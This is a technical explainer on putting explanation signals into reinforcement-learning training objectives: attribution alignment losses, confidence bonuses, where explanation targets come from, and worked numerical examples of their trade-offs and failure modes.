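# Explanation signals in the training of reinforcement-learning policies: alignment losses, confidence rewards and their trade-offs

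## What does it mean to put an explanation into a policy's training objective?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error, taking actions in an environment and adjusting its behaviour according to the rewards that follow. The agent's policy is the function that maps what it observes to a choice of action. Today that function is usually a neural network with too many parameters for anyone to read, so researchers have built explainers, procedures that report which parts of an input drove a given output. They mostly run explainers on finished policies, which produces post-hoc explanations and leaves the policies unchanged. In a smaller body of work, researchers run the explainer during training and feed the result back as a penalty or bonus, so that the explanation helps to shape the policy it describes.

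### How a policy learns

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard vocabulary. At each step the agent is in a state, picks an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. In the Atari games on which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained their agent, the state was the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, the action was one of 4 to 18 moves, and the reward came from changes in the score. What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

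Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

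Q-learning trains a network to estimate Q. After each step, the algorithm compares the network's estimate Q(s, a) with a target, r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. Suppose the reward is 1, the best next action has an estimated value of 5, and γ is 0.99. The target is then 5.95, and if the network estimated Q(s, a) at 5, gradient descent on the squared error raises that estimate slightly. The policy is implicit in these estimates, because the agent takes the action with the highest Q, except for a small share of random moves that keep it exploring. Mnih and colleagues also stored past steps in a memory and trained on random samples from it, because consecutive game frames are too similar to make good training data.

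*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts action probabilities directly. The current policy runs for a while to collect data. For each action taken, the algorithm estimates the advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the value function predicted. Gradient ascent then makes actions with positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. PPO's distinctive feature is a clip that limits the incentive for large changes. With the clip at 0.2, if an action with positive advantage had probability 0.30, raising its probability above 0.36 doesn't increase the objective any further. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, the average score was 0.82 with this clip and −0.39 with no restraint on the size of the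 change.

### Four explainers

An attribution is a vector of scores, one per input feature, that measure how much each feature contributed to one output of the model. For a policy, the output is typically the probability of the chosen action. Explanation methods define contribution differently, and some need far more compute than others. The amount of compute matters little for a post-hoc explanation of one decision, but a great deal inside a training loop that may run for millions of steps.

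The general method that needs the least computation is to take the derivative of the output with respect to each input feature. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from the linear case, where a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the input gradients. A pixel has a large gradient if changing it slightly would change the score a lot. Computing the gradients takes a single backward pass. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) reports that this took 0.000045 seconds on a laptop for one image of a handwritten digit, compared with 1.54 seconds for LIME, which fits a small linear model to many perturbed copies of the input. However, gradients are local, so far from the point where the model would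 change its answer they can shrink to almost nothing, even for features that matter.

SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), divides a model's output among its features by a rule from cooperative game theory. It reveals the features one at a time, records how much the expected output changes at each step, and averages these changes over every possible order. One test case in the paper is a sickness score that equals 5 if a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, the calculation starts from neither symptom. Whichever symptom comes first adds 5 and the second subtracts 3, so each gets an average of 1, and the two add up to the score of 2. The number of feature combinations doubles with every feature, from about a thousand for 10 features to over a billion for 30,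 so in practice the values are estimated by sampling. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain a digit image, and they describe faster versions that use the structure of particular models.

Some policies take a graph as input, such as a map of which processes on a computer network started which others. GNNExplainer, by Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), explains such models by learning a mask that gives each edge a number between 0 and 1, which scales how much information passes along it. A second mask does the same for node features. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the model's prediction probable, while penalties push them to be small, with values near 0 or 1. The result is a small subgraph that is roughly sufficient for the prediction. On synthetic graphs with a planted pattern, where the right answer was known, the method beat gradient and attention baselines by 17.1%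 on average. But the masks must be trained separately for each explanation, which took 100 to 300 rounds in the original experiments. At 100 rounds each, explaining a million decisions would take 100 million mask updates.

Attention weights require no extra computation, because the model already produces them. A network with an attention layer scores each part of its input, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and uses them to mix the parts. The weights measure how much of each part enters the mixture, which is not quite the same as how much it affects the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting words. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) summarises the debate that followed, reporting that the weights often failed to correlate with gradient importance and that quite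 different weights could often produce the same prediction. Defenders replied that this does not rule attention out as an explanation in every case.

### The objective with two added terms

A regulariser is a term in the training objective that favours some solutions over others that do the task about equally well, but does not itself measure success at the task. A coefficient sets its weight. Reinforcement learning already uses several regularisers. PPO implementations often add a bonus for keeping action probabilities spread out, and some algorithms penalise each new policy for differing from the previous one. *Optimization and Regularization Under Arbitrary Objectives* (2025) observes that the role of such terms is much less explicit in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, where the theory is well developed.

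Explanation signals enter the same way. Phan and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepXplain*, a system for defending computer networks, write the objective in a form general enough to cover most of the field:

J = J_RL − λ1·L_align + λ2·Conf

J_RL is the ordinary objective, the expected return. L_align is the alignment loss, which penalises the distance between the policy's attribution and an explanation target, the attribution the designers want it to have. "Alignment" here does not refer to aligning AI with human values. Conf is the confidence reward, a bonus that grows when an explanation scores high on some measure of reliability. The alignment coefficient λ1 and the confidence coefficient λ2 set how much return the optimiser will give up to lower the alignment loss or raise the confidence reward. When both are zero, the policy is trained on return alone, and any explanation is post-hoc.

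Suppose a policy has three input features and its attribution, scaled to sum to one, is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), while the target is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). With squared distance, the alignment loss is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. This penalty applies even if the policy chooses excellent actions, because its attribution differs from the target, mostly on the first feature.

The formula hides a difference in how the two terms reach the network. An alignment loss is differentiable: the attribution φ depends on the network's parameters θ, so calculus gives the direction in which to change θ to bring φ closer to the target t. With the target held fixed,

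∂L_align/∂θ = 2·Σᵢ (φᵢ − tᵢ)·∂φᵢ/∂θ

If φ is an input gradient, the last factor is a derivative of a derivative, and training needs a second pass of differentiation, which standard software can do. Differentiating a sampled SHAP value or a mask learned over 100 rounds is more awkward. This is one reason to explain the policy with a fast, smooth method and use the slower method to produce the target. The benefit is a specific correction, with a separate error for every feature. The update can change which features the network uses even where the chosen action stays the same.

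When an explanation score is used as a reward, the explainer returns the score at each step and the training code adds it to the existing reward: r′ₜ = rₜ + λ2·Confₜ. The algorithm then credits this bonus to the actions that came before. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.05 adds about 0.043 to the return of an action taken 15 steps earlier. The score doesn't need to be differentiable, so any program can compute it. Murphy describes a similar use of rewards in exploration bonuses, which agents receive for trying actions they have rarely tried in a given state. However, the update only makes actions more or less likely. If the score also depends on the policy's own parameters, as it does when the policy's attribution is part of the calculation, the update ignores that dependence. The agent can therefore learn only to take actions and reach states where scores are high.

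The route a term takes depends on the implementation, not only on the formula. A programmer could compute L_align and subtract it from the reward as a single number, which would lose the per-feature directions. Phan and Bauschert call their alignment term a loss, but they report that an "augmented reward" replaces the standard one in their PPO updates, which fits the reward route better than the differentiated one.

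### From classifiers to policies

The idea predates its use in reinforcement learning. Simonyan and colleagues ended their 2013 paper with a plan to build saliency maps into learning. In 2017, Ross and colleagues trained classifiers to be "right for the right reasons". They were worried about shortcut features, which predict the answer in the training data without causing it. They cite a hospital model that learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk in pneumonia patients. Patients with asthma in the data had done well because they had received better care, so a hospital that used the model to set priorities would have endangered them.

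The loss used by Ross and colleagues has three parts. The first is the usual penalty for wrong answers. The second penalises the squared input gradient on features that annotators have marked as irrelevant in a mask. The third is an ordinary penalty on large weights. Its coefficient, λ2 in their notation, is unrelated to the confidence coefficient above. They chose to shrink gradients on irrelevant features rather than enlarge them on relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

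To test the penalty, the experimenters added a small grey square to a corner of each handwritten digit image. Its shade revealed the digit during training but was random at test time. A network that reached 96% test accuracy on the plain images reached only 55% on these. Applying the penalty to the squares fully restored its accuracy. The result is clean partly because the experimenters knew exactly where the shortcut was. They also tried a method without annotations, in which they trained a model, found where its gradients were largest, and then trained another with a penalty in those places. On the digit images, one repetition restored normal accuracy, though someone still has to judge which of the resulting models bases its predictions on better reasons.

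A second motive is to learn from less data. On small artificial images that two different rules could classify, a mask that penalised everything except the four corner pixels brought the network to 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. The saving depends on which rule the mask favours. A mask that penalised the corners, and so pushed the network towards the other rule, made accuracy worse until the training set was large.

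The third motive, auditability, matters more for agents than for classifiers because agents act. Phan and Bauschert's system can cut a machine off from the network or revoke someone's credentials, and they argue that human analysts must be able to check the evidence for such a step. In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) call the lack of explainability the main bottleneck to using deep reinforcement learning outside simulation. An explanation helps with auditing only if it is true of the policy, which is disputed for saliency maps in particular.

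Later work on classifiers keeps this form of loss but interprets it more cautiously. *Right for Better Reasons* constrains influence functions instead of input gradients, on the grounds that input gradients only approximate the decision boundary. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) still adds a weighted attribution term to the task loss, but treats the human prior as "weak, potentially incomplete guidance" and warns that overlap with the prior does not establish causal reliance.

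Ross and colleagues had the advantage of a fixed dataset, so an annotator could mark each example. An agent generates its own data, and Mnih and colleagues point out that the distribution of that data shifts as the agent learns new behaviour. An annotator therefore cannot mark all the states before training. Unless a single mask fits every state, a person, another model or the system's own explainer has to keep supplying targets as the policy changes.

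## How does an alignment loss change what a policy learns?

A policy with two weights, w1 and w2, can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose an agent observes two features, x1 and x2, each either 1 or −1, and chooses between actions A and B. It takes A with probability σ(w1x1 + w2x2), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. A earns the reward when x1 = 1 and B earns it when x1 = −1, so x1 is the true cause. In training, x2 always equals x1, so x2 is a shortcut feature.

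*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shortcut in a real setting, where a driving policy is trained on video from inside a car with a brake light on its dashboard. The light is on whenever the driver brakes, so the policy can learn to brake when the light is on and never learn about traffic lights. This policy is trained by imitation learning, which means it copies recorded human actions instead of maximising reward. Much of the work on alignment losses uses imitation learning. Training then minimises the copying error instead of maximising the return, and the penalty works in the same way.

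### One update, step by step

Suppose ordinary training has produced the weights w = (1, 3). The first step is to compute the policy's attribution. Here the explainer is the input gradient of the weighted sum w1x1 + w2x2, which is simply (w1, w2), or (1, 3). Normalising divides the size of each score by the total:

φᵢ = |wᵢ| / (|w1| + |w2|)

This gives the attribution φ = (0.25, 0.75). Someone who knows that x1 matters most might supply the target t = (0.8, 0.2). The squared distance between the two is 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605.

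The last step is to differentiate that distance with respect to the weights. While both weights are positive, increasing w1 raises φ1 at a rate of w2/(w1 + w2)² = 3/16, and increasing w2 lowers it at a rate of w1/(w1 + w2)² = 1/16. The other share, φ2, moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The chain rule then gives

∂L/∂w1 = −0.4125 and ∂L/∂w2 = 0.1375

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises w1 and lowers w2. With the coefficient and step size both set to 1, the new weights are about (1.41, 2.86), the attribution is (0.33, 0.67) and the loss falls to 0.44.

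### Policies that training reward cannot tell apart

If the reward keeps w1 + w2 at 4, repeated updates lead to w = (3.2, 0.8), where the attribution equals the target and the loss is zero. In training, this policy behaves exactly like the one with weights (1, 3), because x1 and x2 are always equal and only the sum of the weights matters. Both policies take the right action with probability σ(4) = 0.98. The reward changes both weights by equal amounts, so with reward alone, the difference between them stays at its random initial value.

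The policies behave differently when x2 flips sign. With x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, the weighted sum is −2 for the original weights and 2.4 for the new ones.

| Weights (w1, w2) | Attribution | P(right action) in training | P(right action) when x2 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| (3.2, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| (0.8, 3.2) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| (6.4, 1.6) | (0.8, 0.2) | 1.00 | 0.99 |
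| (0.4, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| (3.2, −0.8) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.92 | 0.98 |

In the third row, the target is reversed to (0.2, 0.8). The alignment loss again reaches zero and the training reward is again unchanged, but the policy now does worse after the flip than it would without the loss. An alignment loss therefore selects among policies that earn the same training reward, and whether it selects a good one depends on the target.

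Ross and colleagues produced the same effect in a real network with their small artificial images. A rule about the corner pixels and a rule about three pixels in the top row fitted these images equally well. The network learned the corner rule on every random restart until a penalty on gradients at the corners made it learn the top-row rule instead. The switch was gradual, and the network used a mixture of the two rules over a wide range of penalties. Penalising both rules reduced accuracy to chance, because no third rule fitted the data.

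The policies in the last three rows of the table have the same attribution as the one in the second row but behave differently. Normalising preserves the proportions between features but discards their strength. Doubling both weights, from (3.2, 0.8) to (6.4, 1.6), therefore leaves the loss at zero, as does dividing the original weights by eight, which makes the policy barely better than chance. Only the reward keeps the policy decisive. Taking absolute values also discards the sign, so the loss is the same for a policy that follows x2 and one that does the opposite of what x2 suggests. A designer who cares about direction has to keep the signs in both the attribution and the target.

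### Differentiating through the explainer

In the example, the attribution is the weights themselves, so differentiating it is trivial. In a deep network f with parameters θ, an alignment loss on input gradients needs the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂θ∂x, so the software has to record the backward pass that produced the gradient and differentiate through it. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) point out in *Interpretations are Useful* that this requires every component of the network to be twice differentiable, and that even the simplest gradient-based penalties more than double memory use.

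Contextual decomposition avoids the second derivative needed to train on gradient-based attributions, because it computes attributions during the forward pass. It splits the signal in each layer into a part that comes from a chosen group of features and a part that comes from everything else. At the output, the first part is the group's score, which ordinary backpropagation can adjust. The method also lets a programmer freeze the early layers of a pretrained network and train only the last ones.

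Rieger and colleagues tested alignment losses on photographs of skin lesions, where about half of the benign images, and none of the malignant ones, contained a coloured patch. On test images without patches, a network trained normally had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.56. Penalising the importance that contextual decomposition assigned to the patches raised the score to 0.61, while penalising input gradients there, as in the method of Ross and colleagues, lowered it to 0.46. The comparison isn't quite fair to the gradient penalty, because it requires second derivatives, and the memory needed to compute them forced the experimenters to use small batches and prevented a wide search for good settings.

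Papers disagree about how much alignment losses slow training. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) uses expected gradients, which average the gradient over points between the input and other training examples. Integrated gradients, an older related method, needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per explanation and can make training up to 30 times slower. Erion and colleagues draw a single random point per example at each step and let the errors average out over training, so they need only one extra gradient calculation. Rieger and colleagues had found expected gradients too slow to test, but Erion and colleagues traced this to errors in the re-implementation and report that their method often trains faster than contextual decomposition. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021)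 still repeats the claim that contextual decomposition is often orders of magnitude faster than gradient-based methods.

Attention weights avoid the problem because the forward pass already computes them, so a loss on them needs only first derivatives. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) applies such a loss to robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The model divides each image into a grid of patches, such as 16 by 16, and compares a vector that summarises the instruction with a vector for each patch. A softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The target starts as a heatmap of where a person would probably look. Adding up the heat within each patch and dividing by the total gives a second set of weights on the same grid. The loss pulls the model's weights towards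 these target weights.

The loss moved attention toward the predicted gaze, raising the share of that gaze contained in the ten patches with the most attention from 19% to 51%. However, these figures describe the attention of the instruction summary. The part of the model that generates movements attends to the image patches separately, so the loss affects the robot's actions only through the layers that this part shares with the instruction summary.

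A penalty on gradients can also be misleading because of saturation, Erion and colleagues' term for gradients shrinking for features that still matter. In the two-feature policy, the gradient of the action's probability is σ(z)(1 − σ(z))·w, where z is the weighted sum. At w = (1, 3), the score for x2 is 0.053. Doubling both weights lowers it to 0.002, because the policy is so confident that small changes in the input barely affect the probability. A penalty on the raw gradient of the probability could therefore shrink even as the policy depended more heavily on x2. Normalising the gradient cancels the factor σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which both features share. Ross and colleagues instead penalise the gradient of the log probabilities, summed over the classes, which worked best in their tests. In the example, doubling the weights moves that score from −2.9 to −6.0, so the penalty grows with the policy's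 dependence on x2.

### Forms of the loss

Squared distance penalizes overshooting and undershooting the target equally, and it suits targets that give a definite value for every feature. In GABRIL, the attribution is the average activity at each position in the network's last convolutional layer, passed through a softmax and enlarged to the size of the image. The target is a mask built from the driver's or player's gaze. *Learning to Explain* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds squared distances on attention scores to the PPO loss.

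KL divergence compares two distributions by the ratios between them:

D(t‖φ) = Σᵢ tᵢ log(tᵢ/φᵢ)

For the two-feature policy at w = (1, 3), the KL divergence is 0.67, and minimizing it also raises w1 and lowers w2. It differs clearly from the squared distance when a policy almost ignores a feature that the target marks as important. Suppose the attribution comes from a softmax over two attention scores, and φ1 is 0.01 while its target is 0.8. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the first score is φ1 − t1, or −0.79. The derivative of the squared distance is only −0.03, because the outputs of a softmax barely change with its scores when one output is close to zero. The KL gradient is therefore about 25 times as large in this case, where the attribution is far from its target and most needs correcting.

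The loss is also asymmetric. The human map comes first in the formula, so places where that map is zero add nothing to the sum. Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020) chose the loss for this reason in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*. When they compared a trained PPO agent with human players of the Atari game Breakout, the agent attended to everything that people looked at, and to other parts of the screen as well. People can keep track of things without looking at them, so although a fixation is good evidence that a place matters, the lack of one is poor evidence that it doesn't.

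If the target for three patches is (0.5, 0.5, 0), an attribution of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which puts a fifth of the attention on the unmarked patch, has a divergence of 0.22. An attribution of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), which puts almost no attention on one of the marked patches, has a divergence of 1.62. Swapping the two distributions in the divergence would make the first attribution's penalty infinite. Because the weights sum to one, attention outside the gaze reduces the attention on the marked patches and is penalized indirectly, so the minimum is still an exact match. Saran and colleagues write that attention outside the gaze has no penalty, which is true only of the individual terms.

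Nobody really knows that the right proportions are 0.8 and 0.2. A penalty on activity outside a mask avoids the question, because it needs only a list of what is irrelevant. If the mask marks x2, the penalty on the squared input gradient is w2², which is 9 at the original weights. Its derivative is 6 for w2 and 0 for w1. If w2 dropped to zero at once, the policy would have weights (1, 0) and take the right action in training only 73% of the time. The reward would then strengthen w1 until the policy was confident again, close to (4, 0), where the flip does no harm. Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, apply the same idea to a network's internal activity instead of its gradients:

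L = L_copy + λ·‖(1 − g) ⊙ ψ²‖

Here g is a map with values near 1 on relevant objects, ψ is the activity at each position, and ⊙ multiplies the two position by position. This form needs only first derivatives. But activity isn't the same as influence, since a later layer can multiply a small activation by a large weight. Such penalties also depend on the absolute size of the activations, so training can lower the penalty by shrinking them all, and only the task loss prevents this.

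A fourth approach compares outputs instead of attributions. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, rank the input features by gradient, replace those at the bottom with random values, and penalise the KL divergence between the network's outputs on the full and the altered input. A network can satisfy this only if the features it ranks lowest really don't matter to it. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, adapt it to Q-learning:

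L = (Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a))²

M is a mask that keeps the pixels with the highest attribution and blanks out the rest. This loss uses gradients only to rank features, so it needs no second derivatives, but it needs extra passes through the network. In Ismail and colleagues' experiments, an epoch of training on small photographs went from 24 to 75 seconds, and memory use doubled.

Some penalties set no target for individual features. Erion and colleagues reward attributions for general properties, such as being similar for neighbouring pixels or concentrated on few features. In one test on photographs, the smoothness penalty more than doubled accuracy under heavy noise but lowered accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%. These general properties can't identify a shortcut. In the two-feature example, (4, 0) and (0, 4) are equally concentrated, and a policy that starts at (1, 3) is closer to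 (0, 4), the wrong one.

### Where targets come from

People can provide targets by marking features or by having their eyes tracked. Marking is slow, but a few marked examples can be enough. Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 annotated examples to switch their network from one rule to the other, or only 50 if every training batch included them. Eye tracking takes no extra effort from someone who is already demonstrating the task, but it records only one point at a time. Banayeeanzade and colleagues therefore blur each fixation and add weaker, wider traces of the fixations in the frames just before and after, because people remember what they have seen and look ahead to what will soon matter.

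Their argument for gaze rests on the explicit assumption that where an expert looks doesn't depend on the shortcuts. If the driver looks at the traffic light and never at the dashboard, the distribution of gaze is the same whether the brake light is on or off. They prove that the brake light then doesn't affect the policy either, provided that the gaze map determines everything in the network's internal representation. They don't expect either condition to hold exactly, because experts get distracted and a representation containing only gaze information would be too poor to choose good actions. A gaze map also marks only places, so it can't correct a shortcut in time, such as repeating the previous action because actions seldom change.

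Rules cost less than human annotators but can be systematically wrong. Rieger and colleagues found the patches in the skin photographs by looking for regions whose colour differed from that of typical Caucasian skin. This rule could mark the skin itself as irrelevant in patients with other skin colours. They warn that wrong or biased explanations will produce a wrong and biased model, just as wrong labels would.

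Another model can keep supplying targets as the agent reaches new states. Marking every frame by hand would have been infeasible and repetitive, so Ji and colleagues had people annotate a set of game screens, trained a separate network on the annotated screens, and used its output as the target during PPO training. Gong and colleagues instead use a vision-language model, without human annotation, to identify which objects matter for the demonstrated action.

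The effect of an alignment loss depends heavily on the quality of the model that supplies its targets. Pani and Yang kept the loss the same and changed only the target, using a simulated benchmark in which a robot must pick up an object from ten different locations. The policy succeeded 85.9% of the time without an alignment loss, 95.5% with targets from a gaze predictor that processes short video clips, and 86.3% with targets from one that processes single images. With a uniform target, which spreads attention evenly over the image, success fell to 57.1%. Even the best targets didn't help at every location. They raised success from 50% to 100% for objects next to a plate but lowered it from 80% to 73% for objects in a drawer.

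The better predictor's gaze maps also resembled people's. The 64 regions it predicted had an 82% overlap (shared area divided by combined area) with the 64 regions people looked at most when they watched the same simulation videos. However, watching a robot isn't the same as controlling one. In later tests on six real-robot tasks in *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), gaze recorded from human operators gave a success rate of 73.5%, compared with 67.2% for predicted gaze.

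### Targets that move

Taking the target from the policy's own explainer requires the fewest resources, because it needs neither people nor a second model. Ismail et al. and Bertoin et al. both do this. But the target depends on the parameters it is supposed to correct, and it changes whenever they do. Ismail et al. compute a new mask for every batch.

In the two-feature example, this makes the outcome depend on the initial weights. At w = (1, 3), x1 has the smaller gradient, so the mask removes it. If the loss compares the weighted sums with and without x1, the penalty is w1² and training lowers w1. With the sum of the weights still at 4, the policy ends up at (0, 4), and its probability of choosing the right action after the flip falls from 0.12 to 0.02. A policy that starts at (2.1, 1.9) ends up at (4, 0), where that probability is 0.98, while one that starts at (1.9, 2.1) moves to the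 shortcut. The loss amplifies the policy's initial preference, so when the weights start nearly equal, a tiny difference between them decides which feature the policy relies on.

Bertoin and colleagues describe the loop as a virtuous circle in which sharper attributions and better features reinforce each other. They acknowledge that the loop depends on reasonably good initial attributions. They also train the network to predict its own mask from an altered version of the image, such as one with a different background. This brings in some outside knowledge, because the designers choose alterations that shouldn't affect the decision. The added training would help against a shortcut in the background, but not against one that the alterations leave intact.

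Q-learning has a moving target too, since r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) contains the network's own estimates. But that target also contains r, the reward from the environment, which gradually corrects the estimates. An attribution that a policy computes about itself includes no such external signal. Targets from people or a separately trained model don't change when the policy's parameters do, although they can become less reliable as the agent reaches states unlike those the annotators labelled or the model was trained on.

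## What does a confidence reward pay a policy for?

Most confidence rewards don't use an explanation target, so they avoid the problem of finding a good one. The agent learns whatever behaviour raises the explanation's score, so what the score measures matters a great deal. Papers call the score confidence, certainty or reliability, but the formulas mostly measure three simpler properties: completeness, concentration and consistency.

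### Completeness, concentration and consistency

Completeness is the share of the total importance that an explanation covers. If a policy's attribution over three features is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), an explanation that includes only the first two has completeness 0.9. The explainer's designer can largely choose this number. Phan and Bauschert's confidence score combines all three properties, but they keep enough graph nodes in each explanation to cover at least 90% of the importance, so completeness is high whatever the policy does.

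Concentration measures how few features carry the importance. Most formulas for it use Shannon entropy, which is high when the shares pᵢ are even and zero when one feature has everything:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy H of an attribution over n features is at most log n, so 1 − H/log n gives a concentration score between 0 and 1. The attribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.80 out of a possible 1.10, so its concentration score is 0.27.

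Consistency measures how similar two attributions are, often by their cosine. The cosine of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) is 0.60. If one attribution comes from a person, the score brings in outside knowledge, much as an alignment loss with a human target does. If both come from explainers running on the same model, a high score means only that the explainers produce similar attributions for that model.

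A policy can get a perfect result on all three scores and still be wrong. Suppose the two-feature policy from the earlier example has weights (0, 4), so it relies entirely on the shortcut x2 and nearly always fails when x2 flips. All three scores are 1, because an explanation that names x2 covers all the importance, that importance is concentrated in one feature, and input gradients and SHAP agree. With weights (0, −4), the policy is right only 2% of the time even in training, but the scores stay at 1 because they use magnitudes. A score would have to take the outcome into account to reflect whether the policy is right. Rewards for calibrated confidence in language models do this by comparing a model's stated confidence with whether its answer was correct.

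### A bonus for concentrated attributions

*Explanation-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy 6G RAN Slicing* (Rezazadeh, Chergui and Mangues-Bafalluy, 2023) describes an early use of such a score to train agents. The task is network slicing, in which a mobile operator divides one physical network into several virtual ones with different guarantees. The simulated base station has 100 blocks of radio capacity and three slices: one for traffic that needs very low latency (at most 10 milliseconds), one for broadband (40 ms) and one for large numbers of connected machines (20 ms). Each slice has its own Q-learning agent, which requests blocks in multiples of ten. The agent observes three features: the average signal quality of the slice's users, the slice's traffic, and the capacity the other agents have left.

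The bonus takes four steps to compute. The program draws a batch of 32 past transitions from memory and calculates SHAP values for the features in each one. A softmax then turns the magnitudes of the SHAP values, αᵢ, into shares:

pᵢ = exp|αᵢ| / Σⱼ exp|αⱼ|

The program then computes the entropy of these shares for each of the 32 transitions in the batch. The bonus is one divided by the largest of these entropies. The agent's total reward is the ordinary reward plus μ times the bonus, where μ is the weight called λ2 in the general objective.

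The table shows the bonus for a batch in which every transition has the same SHAP values, with the bounded concentration score for comparison.

| SHAP values | Entropy H | Bonus 1/H | Concentration 1 − H/log 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.10 | 0.91 | 0 |
| (0.35, 0.05, 0.05) | 1.09 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| (3.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.37 | 2.7 | 0.67 |
| (7, 1, 1) | 0.035 | 29 | 0.97 |

The last three rows have the same proportions between features, but their bonuses range from 0.92 to 29. The exponentials depend on the absolute differences between SHAP values, so the units matter. Rezazadeh and colleagues plot SHAP values in blocks of capacity. If a programmer expressed the same allocations in chunks of ten blocks, every SHAP value would shrink to a tenth, and a bonus of 2.7 would become 0.92, even though the agent would behave as before.

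The bonus also has no upper limit, because the entropy can get arbitrarily close to zero. *SliceOps* (Rezazadeh, Chergui and colleagues, 2023), a second article on the same method, reports one SHAP value of 10.34. If the other two were 0.5 throughout the batch, the bonus would be about 870. The ordinary reward never exceeds 0.25 when the gap between what a slice gets and what it needs is within the acceptable range. With three features, the bonus is at least 0.91 before it is weighted by μ, so the balance between bonus and ordinary reward depends entirely on μ, and neither article gives its value.

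Because the bonus uses the largest entropy, it depends only on the transition with the least concentrated SHAP values. If 31 transitions have SHAP values of (3.5, 0.5, 0.5) and one has three equal values, the bonus is 0.91, the same as if all 32 had equal values.

Rezazadeh and colleagues interpret low entropy as certainty about the action, but the entropy of an attribution measures its spread across features, which is different from uncertainty about the decision. An agent can be uncertain between two allocations because of a single feature, or certain of one because three features all point to it. A spread-out attribution may also be right for slicing, because a block carries less data over a weak signal, so the number of blocks a slice needs depends on both traffic and signal quality.

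Their own example shows that a larger bonus need not mean better decisions. Early in training, the agent gave the low-latency slice about 7 blocks, mainly because its users had a weak signal (SHAP value −4.32). By episode 500, it gave the slice about 14 blocks, mainly because of the traffic (SHAP value 3.5). They regard the later behaviour as the best policy. But if the other two features had SHAP values of 0.5 in both cases, a batch of decisions like the early one would receive a bonus of 4.9, compared with 2.7 for a batch like the later one.

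### Which action earns the bonus?

An agent can learn from a reward only if the reward depends on what the agent does. In the published algorithm, the agent acts and receives the ordinary reward plus the bonus from the step before. The program then draws a new batch and computes the next bonus. The bonus the agent receives at step t comes from transitions already in memory before it chose its action, so the bonus is the same whether the agent requests 10 blocks or 50.

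Earlier actions can affect the bonus slightly, since they determine which states enter the memory and how the network changes. But the memory holds 20,000 transitions, so once it is full, each has a 0.16% chance of being in the next batch of 32. A sampled transition affects the bonus only if it has the highest entropy in the batch.

A bonus that doesn't depend on the action leaves the ranking of actions unchanged in a task that never ends. A constant bonus of c per step adds c + γc + γ²c + …, or c/(1 − γ), to the value of every action. With the discount factor used here, 0.99, and a weight of 1, a steady bonus of 0.91 adds 91. Two allocations worth 5 and 6 become worth 96 and 97, so the second still ranks higher. The ranking is also unchanged in a task of fixed length, where the same bonus adds 8.7 to both values with ten steps left. A bonus that fluctuates for reasons unrelated to the agent's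 actions adds noise but, on average, favours no action.

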